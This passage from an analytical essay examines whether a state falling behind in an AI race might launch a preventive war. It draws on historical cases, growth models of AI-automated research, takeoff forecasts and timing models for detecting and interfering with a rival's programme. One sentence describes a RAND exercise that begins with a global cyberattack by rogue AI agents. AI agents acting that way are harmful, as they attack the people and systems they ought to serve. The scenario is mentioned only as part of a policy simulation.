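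The bias can also run the other way, because governments may hide a preventive motive to avoid looking like aggressors, as Germany did when it waited for Russia to mobilise. This makes private records more useful than speeches, but officials argue for their preferred policies in private too. The strongest evidence is a change in behaviour that follows a change in the balance, such as American policy on Berlin after 1952.

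Even sincere leaders were often mistaken. Van Evera thinks many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that started them. He thinks Germany's window in 1914 wasn't real, and Japan's in 1941 was too small to make the war worthwhile. He also finds some successes, including Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's on Egypt in 1967. So leaders have good reason to distrust their sense that they must act before a window closes, but the history doesn't show that they would always be wrong.

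The biggest gap in this evidence concerns rivals that both have nuclear weapons. Van Evera tests only one such case, the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, when the Soviet arsenal was still small. The United States adopted tougher policies but did not start a preventive war. That is mildly reassuring about A and B, but it is only one case, and B might expect an outcome much worse than parity.

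### Shifts that take months

None of the main cases involves a state that went from rough equality to dominance in a few months. Germany expected Russia's rise to take about three years. The American oil embargo was closer to such a sudden shift, because it changed Japan's prospects almost overnight. Japan still had up to two years of oil left, but it attacked about five months later. This shows how quickly a government can choose war when its time seems limited, though Japan had been preparing its navy since 1937.

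Preparation matters because a short window can close before a state can use it. Paul cites the political scientist John Oneal's definition that time is short when the preferred option would take nearly as long as the time available, or longer, to carry out. If B needs a year to prepare an attack and A will be out of reach in six months, B has a motive to attack but cannot do so in time. If B already has a plan and the means to carry it out, as Germany did in 1914 and Japan did in 1941, the same six months could be very dangerous.

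A shift lasting months would also leave less time for an unrelated crisis to set off a war. Germany's generals had worried about Russia for at least a year and a half before the assassination caused such a crisis. One would be less likely to occur within a six-month window. But the shift could itself cause a crisis, especially if B demanded that A stop and A refused.

The better-supported danger of a short window is haste. After the American landing at Inchon in September 1950, the United States had a brief chance to destroy North Korea's retreating army before it could regroup. Van Evera says President Truman decided within 9 to 12 days of the landing to let US forces cross into the North, before China had managed to give a clear warning. China attacked in late November. Truman was already fighting a war and didn't want another one with China, so the crossing wasn't a preventive attack.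 But it shows how a window of a few weeks can lead a government into a war it is trying to avoid.

The historical record suggests that a shift in AI power that takes months would be most dangerous when the state falling behind already has a way to strike, believes the loss will be severe and lasting, and has no agreement it trusts. The record does not provide a reliable estimate of how often such a state would attack. Leaders who did attack could usually estimate how much time they had left from something they could count, such as Russian railways, American battleships or barrels of oil.

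## How fast AI progress could become

To judge when A's AI will be out of reach, B's leaders need a theory of how research speeds up once AI does much of it, because they have nothing like battleships or barrels of oil to count. The existing theory allows for anything from a brief spurt to a decade of progress in a year, depending on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that even fully automated research could slow down if ideas get harder to find or something other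 than labour runs short.

AI companies already use AI for part of the work of building AI. At Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, people wrote the code themselves until 2023, then started copying short snippets from chatbots. Since 2025 they have used coding agents that can write and edit whole files, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. These loops run at very different speeds. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, while developing a better way of training AI might take months. The fastest forecasts therefore concern software,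 and usually assume that the stock of chips stays the same.

### The standard growth model

Recent models mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/dt = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- *A* (here a quantity, not the state A) is algorithmic efficiency. It doubles when researchers halve the computing power needed to train AI to a given level.
- d*A*/dt is the rate at which efficiency improves.
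- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is how much extra labour helps. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress about 41% faster.
- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve a growth rate about 29% lower once efficiency has doubled.

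With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But if AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips do more research, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Holding computing power fixed and choosing units that remove the constants gives:

d*A*/dt = *A*^(1−β+λ)

The growth rate is this divided by *A*, or *A*^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and stays exponential if r is exactly 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, so his figures aren't comparable.)

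Suppose efficiency first doubles in four months and λ − β is 0.3, as it would be if λ were 0.8 and β were 0.5. Each doubling then takes about 0.81 of the time of the one before: 4 months, then 3.2, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7. Small changes in λ − β make a large difference:

| λ − β | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 months | About 14 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 20 months |
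| −0.3 | 9.2 months | About 32 months |

Acceleration also makes a lead of fixed length more valuable. A rival four months behind on the same path has half the leader's efficiency after the first doubling, but only about a quarter after the fifth doubling in the accelerating case.

If that case continued without limit, the doublings would get so short that efficiency would become infinite after about 21 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The model can at best describe part of a takeoff, and B's leaders can't use it to predict when the acceleration would stop.

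### Estimates of r

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, and steady growth has required ever more research effort. It is less clear how strong this effect is in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates span both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it, but they rest on measures of research inputs and outputs that the post calls very imperfect.

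A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, that staff at leading laboratories grow two- to threefold a year, and that the total stock of chips grows 3.3-fold. If staff grow 2.5-fold and chips make up the other two-thirds of research effort, total effort roughly triples each year. The published estimates of algorithmic progress that they list then give these values of r:

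| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| The whole training process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| The whole training process, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The top three rows leave out improvements from later stages, so they probably understate r for the whole process. But the high figure is also uncertain, because it is hard to estimate the computing power used for models released since 2024. The data are compatible with either a takeoff that speeds up or one that slows down and ends.

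### Experiments, easy gains and bottlenecks

An r above 1 isn't enough if research also needs something that AI can't supply, such as computing power. Laboratories use most of their research computing power to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments.

In this model, the strength of the loop is r multiplied by how much research effort rises when AI improves and by how much AI improves when algorithms do. Progress accelerates only if the product exceeds 1. Suppose AI takes over the labour, which is a third of research effort, while experiments make up the rest and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling efficiency then doubles the AI labour but raises total research effort by only about 26%. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3, which is higher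 than any figure in the table.

This may be too pessimistic. More efficient algorithms could reduce the compute each experiment needs, and better AI researchers might waste fewer experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

If AI helps with only some parts of research, it would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, AI that nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

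Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that picks apples. It can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, but its speed there is a poor guide to how it will do with the rest of the tree. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, studied this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that contestants made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 for computing power and other costs to improve the already highly optimised version from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

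The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, and newer models might do better. But a laboratory that hands its research to AI would soon run out of easy improvements too.

### The length of each cycle

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but each new AI system takes time to design and train before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He proves that progress can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough, however large the gain from each generation.

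Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far. If each generation took at least a month, for example, A's laboratories could complete no more than 12 a year. He thinks progress could plausibly start at its human-driven rate, speed up as AI shortened the cycle, and then settle at a much faster but steady rate. Progress would eventually slow as AI approached some limit, such as a shortage of training data or the best that silicon chips can do.

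A minimum generation time is only mildly reassuring for B. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce as much progress each year as humans would make in a decade. He also thinks faster progress would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

### Measuring the pace

Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would accelerate even if the laboratories stopped adding people and chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability from the research institute Epoch AI. They calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though that figure has been rising lately.

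On those figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. In the same model, efficiency would still grow about 2.5 times as fast in the long run as it would with no loop, provided that staff and computing power kept growing. B could therefore face a large speed-up well before the loop could sustain itself.

The 9% is a rough estimate, and engineering is only part of research. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but find overwhelming evidence for none of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

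Watching the pace of progress wouldn't settle the question either, because a few months of fast progress in A's laboratories don't show that a takeoff has begun, and steady progress doesn't show that one is far off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the self-improvement loop with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 the effect dies away. The number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying many more chips.

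How fast progress appears also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds of a program beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and we have no agreed scale for general intelligence that would show which is more useful.

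METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system can complete with a set chance of success, often 50%. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster than exponentially. But METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours, and METR says the current version of the measure doesn't work for horizons beyond that.

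Ord's more basic objection is that even an infinite time horizon would only mean that an AI system never failed at the kinds of computer work in the test. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which research may require. Ord would prefer that AI companies report their generation times, because these limit how explosive progress can become.

### Forecasts of takeoff speed

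The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the terms for takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Much of the present debate is about his moderate range. A takeoff in that range could give governments time to negotiate a response, or it could end before they had agreed on what to discuss.

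In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that if AI comes to do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone will squeeze more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will squeeze more than ten years into less than one. They also estimate r, how much automation would speed up research at the start, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

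These percentages are no more reliable than the guesses behind them. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of Davidson and Houlden's estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The forecast is still useful for comparing assumptions, but it gives B's leaders little reason to prefer 60% to 30% or 80%.

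AI researchers as a group have been more doubtful. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, similar to the results of surveys since 2016. Across this and two related questions, the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but thought one was a serious possibility. The survey dates from 2023, before coding agents, so opinions may have changed.

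Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" unless people agree to slow down. They also count *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, among what might be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported, since ideas tend to get harder to find and a single bottleneck can hold back overall progress. The wide range of estimates for r supports his complaint about the evidence. But that range also allows for a fast takeoff, so it is a better reason to be unsure about one than to rule it out.

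Some sceptics accept that research might speed up but doubt that the rest of the world would keep pace. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' argument that even the best ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, because research on algorithms gives quick, checkable results and most practical tasks don't. A's AI might then train its successors ten times more efficiently while making little progress on anything B fears, such as tracking B's submarines.

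## Whether a rival would have time to notice and act

B's leaders could expect a fast takeoff, want to stop it, and still start too late. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the critical question was how quickly AI progress turns into an advantage compared with how quickly other states adapt. He was discussing whether AI could threaten nuclear arsenals, but the same comparison applies if B wants to interfere with A's programme.

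One clock starts at the first sign of A's takeoff that B could detect and stops when A has a decisive advantage. It measures B's warning time, *W*. The other clock measures B's response, which has four parts:

- *d* is the time B takes to spot the sign and confirm it.
- *a* is the time B's government takes to agree on what the sign means and what to do about it.
- *p* is the time B needs to prepare.
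- *e* is the time B's action needs to take effect on A's programme.

Action can make a difference only if:

*d* + *a* + *p* + *e* < *W*

The left side is B's response time, *R*. A can shorten *W* by hiding its work so that the first sign comes later, and B can shorten *R* by planning before it sees any sign.

### What outsiders can see

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think satellites can easily spot large AI facilities and that computing power is the most robust guide to a country's AI capability. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, mention other clues, such as published test results and energy use. All of these clues are useful, but each has an innocent explanation or leaves something out:

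| What B can observe | What it may reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | How much computing power A will soon have | The centre may serve ordinary customers |
| Chip purchases | The same, but earlier | A may be stockpiling chips, or using old ones better |
| Power use | Whether the chips are running | It doesn't show what they are running |
| Staff | Which kinds of research A is expanding | Companies hire and go quiet for commercial reasons too |
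| Released models | The least that A's laboratories can do | The best model may still be internal |

The information B needs most is largely missing from the table. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much as chips and buildings. Its example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. R1 needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms, and it surprised senior American policymakers and many AI developers.

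A takeoff could be even harder to see. If it came from better software running on the same chips, B's satellite pictures might not change. A's laboratories could also move existing chips from serving customers to doing research, without building anything. Winter-Levy makes a similar distinction about military uses of AI, arguing that rivals would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors to find submarines, but might not notice if it used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects.

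A laboratory's released models can be a fairly up-to-date guide to what it has internally. Miles Brundage, in the collection with Kreps, writes that companies sometimes held finished models back for many months around 2023, while by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks before a release. But released models could become a poorer guide if a laboratory kept its best systems for its own research. Suppose A's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones. That gap would hardly matter in a decade of steady progress, but in a one-year takeoff B could lose a quarter of its warning time.

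Even a well-placed spy might not be able to tell B how capable A's models will be. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the AI safety research institute MIRI, points out that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. A finished model can also improve a lot through further training and better tools. B could therefore know exactly which model A had built and still not know whether it could run A's research by itself.

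According to AI Frontiers, China can monitor American AI development more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at American laboratories is poor and China's closed political system makes Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate. Chinese companies do release many of their models openly, so American analysts can study those. But either government could spread false information to make its progress look slower. Spying is also provocative, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the rival's work.

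### From evidence to a decision

A government may take time to believe even good evidence. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive material from the first Soviet atomic test. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior American officials still doubted, or did not want to believe, that the United States had lost its monopoly until they saw corroborating intelligence. According to the same essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and people may accept only gradually that such a system exists, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence.

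An atomic explosion is also easier to interpret than a report that A's AI has started to choose its own experiments. B's officials would have to agree that the report was accurate, that A's progress would continue, and that the result would endanger B. An official could reasonably accept the first point and reject the others.

RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government on a sudden AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that recommendations in one exercise depended on how much time participants thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought being first would bring a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Another exercise in the *Infinite Potential* series began with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working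 out who was responsible became a central problem. These simulations don't show how long a real government would take, but they suggest that a government in a hurry may save time by skipping the checks that would catch a mistake.

B can save time more safely by planning ahead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney includes contingency plans among the measures that would suit someone who wants threats of interference to restrain the race. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) Such plans would give leaders more options if they suddenly decided to act. But if A discovered the plans, it might conclude that B had already decided to attack.

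### How long the effects last

Acting in time is not enough if A recovers quickly. Delaney counts interference as effective only if it delays the leader by at least six months. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a programme, since developers can restart from a saved version of a model. The essay's author had seen players sabotage each other's programmes in two tabletop exercises. The sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it, though he admits that the sample is small.

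The length of the delay matters mainly relative to B's response time. Suppose B needs five months to respond each time and can repeat the interference indefinitely. If each attempt delays A by six months, A makes no progress, because the next attempt takes effect before A has recovered from the last. If each attempt delays A by only three months, A still makes two months of progress in every five. A programme that was a year from a decisive advantage would then need about two and a half years.

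This is generous to B, because A would probably protect its programme better after the first attempt and might retaliate against B's own laboratories. Each attempt would also carry a new risk of war. But B might need only one delay if it was close behind. If B trailed by six months and its own research continued undisturbed, a six-month delay would let it catch up.

### Three takeoffs, one response time

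Suppose B needs five months to respond: one to confirm the first sign, two to agree on a decision, one to prepare and one for the action to take effect. B must start responding no later than *W* − *R* after the first sign. If B can detect the takeoff as soon as it begins, *W* is the length of the takeoff, and B can watch a fraction 1 − *R*/*W* of the takeoff before it has to start.

| Length of takeoff | Latest date B can start | Share B can watch first |
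|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Three and a half months before the first sign | None |
| One year | Seven months after the first sign | 58% |
| Four years | 43 months after the first sign | 90% |

In the six-week takeoff, B's analysts take a month to confirm that something has changed. Two weeks later, A gains a decisive advantage while B's ministers are still arguing about what the change means. To prevent this, B would have had to start acting before there were any visible signs of the takeoff.

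This case assumes that A's research turns into power immediately, which is doubtful. Winter-Levy thinks some political and institutional limits would remain even in a very fast takeoff, because testing a technology and changing military plans takes states much longer than making a breakthrough. If A needed another six months to turn its AI into a usable capability, *W* would rise to seven and a half months. A five-month response would then fit within that time, if interfering with A's programme still did any good at that stage.

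In the one-year takeoff, B can watch for seven months before it must start its response. The pressure to act peaks around the end of the seventh month, when B can still stop A but has no time left for further study. The pressure should then fall, because a response started later can't take effect before the year is over. But B's leaders won't know the exact date, so they might act in the ninth month in the hope that they still have time.

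Seven months is also a short time for diplomacy. If A and B needed eight months to negotiate limits, B would have to choose between finishing the talks and keeping its ability to act. B could avoid this choice by preparing during the talks. Once only the last month of its response remained, it could keep negotiating until the eleventh month. But A would then face a rival that could act almost at once, which might make A more willing to compromise or more likely to strike first.

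The four-year takeoff leaves time for five rounds of eight-month talks. B can also improve its own AI, look for allies or learn whether A's progress is levelling off. The pressure could still return in the fourth year if none of this worked, since a slow shift can give a patient state a reason to fight. But a takeoff this slow might never give A a decisive advantage, because B would have so long to respond in other ways.

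### Pressure to act on weak evidence

As A approaches the threshold, B gets better evidence but has less time to act on it, which creates "use it or lose it" pressure. For example, suppose that a decisive advantage for A would mean a loss of 100 units for B, that interference has an 80% chance of preventing that advantage, and that interfering brings B an expected loss of 20 units from retaliation and other harm. If *c* is B's confidence that A is heading for such an advantage, the expected gain from acting is 80*c* − 20. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing whenever *c* is above 25%.

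Now suppose B is 30% confident that the danger is real. Acting at once gives an expected gain of 4 units. If B could wait until it knew the truth, it would act only when the danger was real, for an expected gain of 30% of 60, or 18 units. So B should wait. But on the last day B can act, waiting gains it nothing, so it does better to act for the expected 4 units. Its evidence hasn't changed, and the attack would be unnecessary in seven out of ten such cases.

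With a five-month response time, a state that expects a four-year takeoff can watch most of it before it has to act, while one that expects a six-month takeoff has to start after a single month. The timing depends on how long B's leaders expect the takeoff to last, which they could easily get wrong. If they expected a one-year takeoff and the real one took four years, they would act in the seventh month, after seeing only about 15% of it and with years left to negotiate.

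An essay in AI Frontiers describes the same dilemma. A fearful state can wait for clearer information or attack at once, and it may decide that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination by its rival. The essay also warns of a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and tries to strike first.

The pressure to act early depends heavily on how much B would lose by interfering. If it would lose more than 80 units, for example because interfering was likely to lead to nuclear war, B would do better not to act even if it was certain of the danger, so better evidence would make little difference to its decision. A state could face strong pressure to act early if it was considering quiet sabotage, but might face none if it was considering a military strike.

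### When the takeoff outruns any response

Faster takeoffs do not always increase the pressure on B to act, because B has no window at the end once a takeoff is shorter than B's response time. In the six-week case, B gains nothing by starting a response after the first sign, even if its evidence is excellent. B may fear A most at that point, but it has no useful reason to attack.

If B's leaders foresee this, they would be under pressure to act earlier, in response to A's preparations, such as a very large data centre or a plan to automate research. MIRI recommends a similar policy of acting early. It argues that the latest a state could possibly react is when AI systems are already doing the research, and that waiting until then would require monitoring of a speed and quality that look practically unattainable. It would prefer limits on advanced chip production or on large concentrations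 of computing power, which outsiders can monitor much more easily, though it accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Early evidence is also weak. B might be only 5% confident that a particular data centre would lead to a decisive advantage, far below the 25% it needed in the earlier example. So pressure that came earlier could also be too weak for B to use force. Measures less harmful to B might still make sense. If sanctions meant a loss of 2 units for B and had a 50% chance of preventing the danger, B would impose them at any confidence above 4%. A widespread belief in very fast takeoffs might therefore lead to years of sanctions and demands for inspections, with little chance of a last-minute attack.

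If B's leaders don't foresee a fast takeoff, they won't feel this early pressure and will expect to have time to act until it is too late. That lowers the risk of preventive war but leaves B exposed if a decisive advantage is possible.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection mentioned earlier, gives another reason why speed might be safer. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The shorter that period, the fewer chances they have to misjudge each other. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security.

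Kreps's argument depends on visibility as well as speed, since she assumes that governments can follow one another's test results and computing use. A faster takeoff gives B less warning time, but visibility gives it more by letting it notice the first sign earlier. A fast, visible takeoff could therefore leave B as much time as a slower, secret one. A fast, secret takeoff would have little of the benefit Kreps describes.

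### Whether China would notice in time

Delaney applies this reasoning to a race in which the United States leads and China must decide whether to interfere. He argues that a very fast takeoff could surprise China, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He expects the early stages, when American laboratories gradually hand more research to AI, to be the easiest to detect. China also has strong intelligence services and good reason to use them.

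"Months to years" covers very different situations. If China took five months to respond, it would have 19 months to spare in a two-year takeoff, one month in a six-month takeoff, and none in a three-month takeoff. Delaney's argument is therefore much stronger for takeoffs of a year or more.

Delaney gives several counterpoints to his own argument. A large algorithmic breakthrough could cause a sudden jump, though he thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical and turn out to be wrong, China could be working on other approaches when the United States succeeds. Even if China had accurate knowledge of American research, it wouldn't know from that what the resulting technology would do.

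His reply about steady progress is only partly reassuring, because a self-improvement loop can strengthen before any acceleration is visible. The scepticism could disappear more quickly, since one impressive demonstration might change minds in Beijing. But that demonstration might come late in a takeoff, leaving China little time to use what it had learned.

Critics of MAIM are more doubtful that a rival would have time to act. MIRI quotes Dan Hendrycks's prediction that a cycle of fully automated AI research "would likely take months and be discernible", and replies that such a cycle could move too fast for a rival to identify and answer. A critique in AI Frontiers warns that a laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before its rivals had a clear picture of what had happened. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM also published in AI Frontiers, replies that national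 security officials will understand the stakes and have the foresight to respond.

Both sides expect governments to see signs of rapid progress, such as new data centres and better models, but they disagree about whether a government could learn early enough that this progress was leading to a decisive advantage. China, for example, could follow American AI closely for years without knowing when its last chance to act would be.

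Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect either the fall of its Communist Party or the loss of its great-power status if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the two gives a 42% chance that China would both see the danger and interfere effectively, so he thinks it more likely than not that China would fail to do one or the other. These are one researcher's judgements, and the 70% figure covers China's beliefs about superintelligence as well as its ability to notice a takeoff.

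## How many months of lead would amount to a decisive advantage

If B notices A's takeoff too late to stop it, B's safety depends on what A can do with its lead. A six-month lead could give A somewhat better software, or it could let A field weapons that B can't counter. B's leaders can't tell which to expect from the number of months alone, because they also need to know how much A gets done in a month.

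### What six months is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every *T* months in both countries, and B trails A by *L* months on the same path. B is then *L*/*T* doublings behind, so A's capability is 2^(*L*/*T*) times B's. With a six-month lead and a four-month doubling time, A is one and a half doublings ahead and its AI is 2.8 times as capable.

The formula can also be solved for the lead. If A needed *R* times B's capability to dominate B, A would need a lead of *T* × log₂*R* months. Nobody knows what *R* would be, but 32 is a convenient example because it is exactly five doublings.

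| Doubling time | A's advantage with a six-month lead | Lead A needs to be 32 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 5 years |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 20 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 5 months |

If progress is accelerating, *T* keeps changing, but the same reasoning holds. B's analysts would count how many doublings A completed in the last *L* months.

The formula leaves out a lot. A's lead in months could grow if its AI speeds up its research, or shrink through theft. The amount of work a country gets from its AI also depends on how many chips it has. If A's models are 2.8 times as efficient but B has three times as many chips, B can do slightly more AI work than A. Progress might also reach a limit, which would let B catch up.

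The biggest omission is the step from AI capability to power. Better models strengthen A's army only after A has used them to make something.

### From better models to usable power

To turn an idea into a military advantage, A has to research it, design a system, test it, manufacture it and deploy it. AI could help with every step, but each one also includes physical work that takes time.

| Step | What AI might speed up | What takes physical time |
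|---|---|---|
| Research | Mathematics, simulation, analysis | Laboratory experiments |
| Design | Software, circuits, perhaps mechanical parts | Building prototypes |
| Testing | Planning trials, interpreting results | Running the trials and fixing faults |
| Manufacture | Scheduling, controlling robots | Building factories, obtaining materials |
| Deployment | Planning, simulated training | Moving equipment, training crews |

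In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers automated software development the best-established way for AI to speed up military research. Mechanical design is more speculative because current models are poor at physical reasoning, though Pimpale expects them to improve quickly once laboratories pay for suitable training data. Experiments would remain a bottleneck in mechanical design too, however capable the AI became.

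For example, suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with five for research and design and five for everything after that. AI that makes research and design ten times faster would cut the total to five and a half years. Even if research and design took no time, the weapon would still take five years. Robots could shorten the later steps, but A would first have to build them.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that organisations slow things down as much as physics does. Even if an AI system had a brilliant plan for a drone swarm, A would still have to make thousands of small decisions about factories, training and command, and the people making them would disagree. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and he thinks making it so depends more on government and society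 than on AI.

A country that leads in AI may lag in manufacturing. Pimpale thinks a longer race favours China because of its industrial capacity, which it needs to build chips and power data centres.

Because of these delays, the formula for a battlefield advantage should use the doubling time of deployed military strength rather than that of model capability. Suppose A's models double in capability every month, but the strength of its deployed forces doubles only once a year. A six-month lead then makes A's models 64 times as capable as B's, but its forces only 1.4 times as strong.

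Software is the main exception, because A can copy a program without building a factory. A large advantage in hacking could take effect much sooner than an advantage in submarines or missiles.

### The case that a short lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest claims about short leads. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this outcome to the coalition's technological lead, which he puts at 20 to 30 years.

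The comparison depends on how much AI speeds up military technology. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress, similar to the technology gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead equals that gap only if progress is at least 20 times the old pace, and a six-month lead only if it is at least 40 times.

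He also thinks "mere months" could be enough if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. The first superintelligent systems might then be able to disable a rival's forces by hacking, before the leader had built much new hardware.

In the Gulf War, though, the coalition had already manufactured its advanced weapons and trained people to use them. A country with a 20-year lead in military research would first have to do both. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. And as Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in the interview with Rodriguez, technological superiority doesn't always win wars. The United States lost to much less advanced opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

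Aschenbrenner has a rapid intelligence explosion in mind, and discussions of decisive advantage often assume one. Sotala (2016) treats takeoff speed and decisive advantage as separate questions in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, as does Kokotajlo (2019) in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many countries and companies advancing together, but 10 to 100 times faster.

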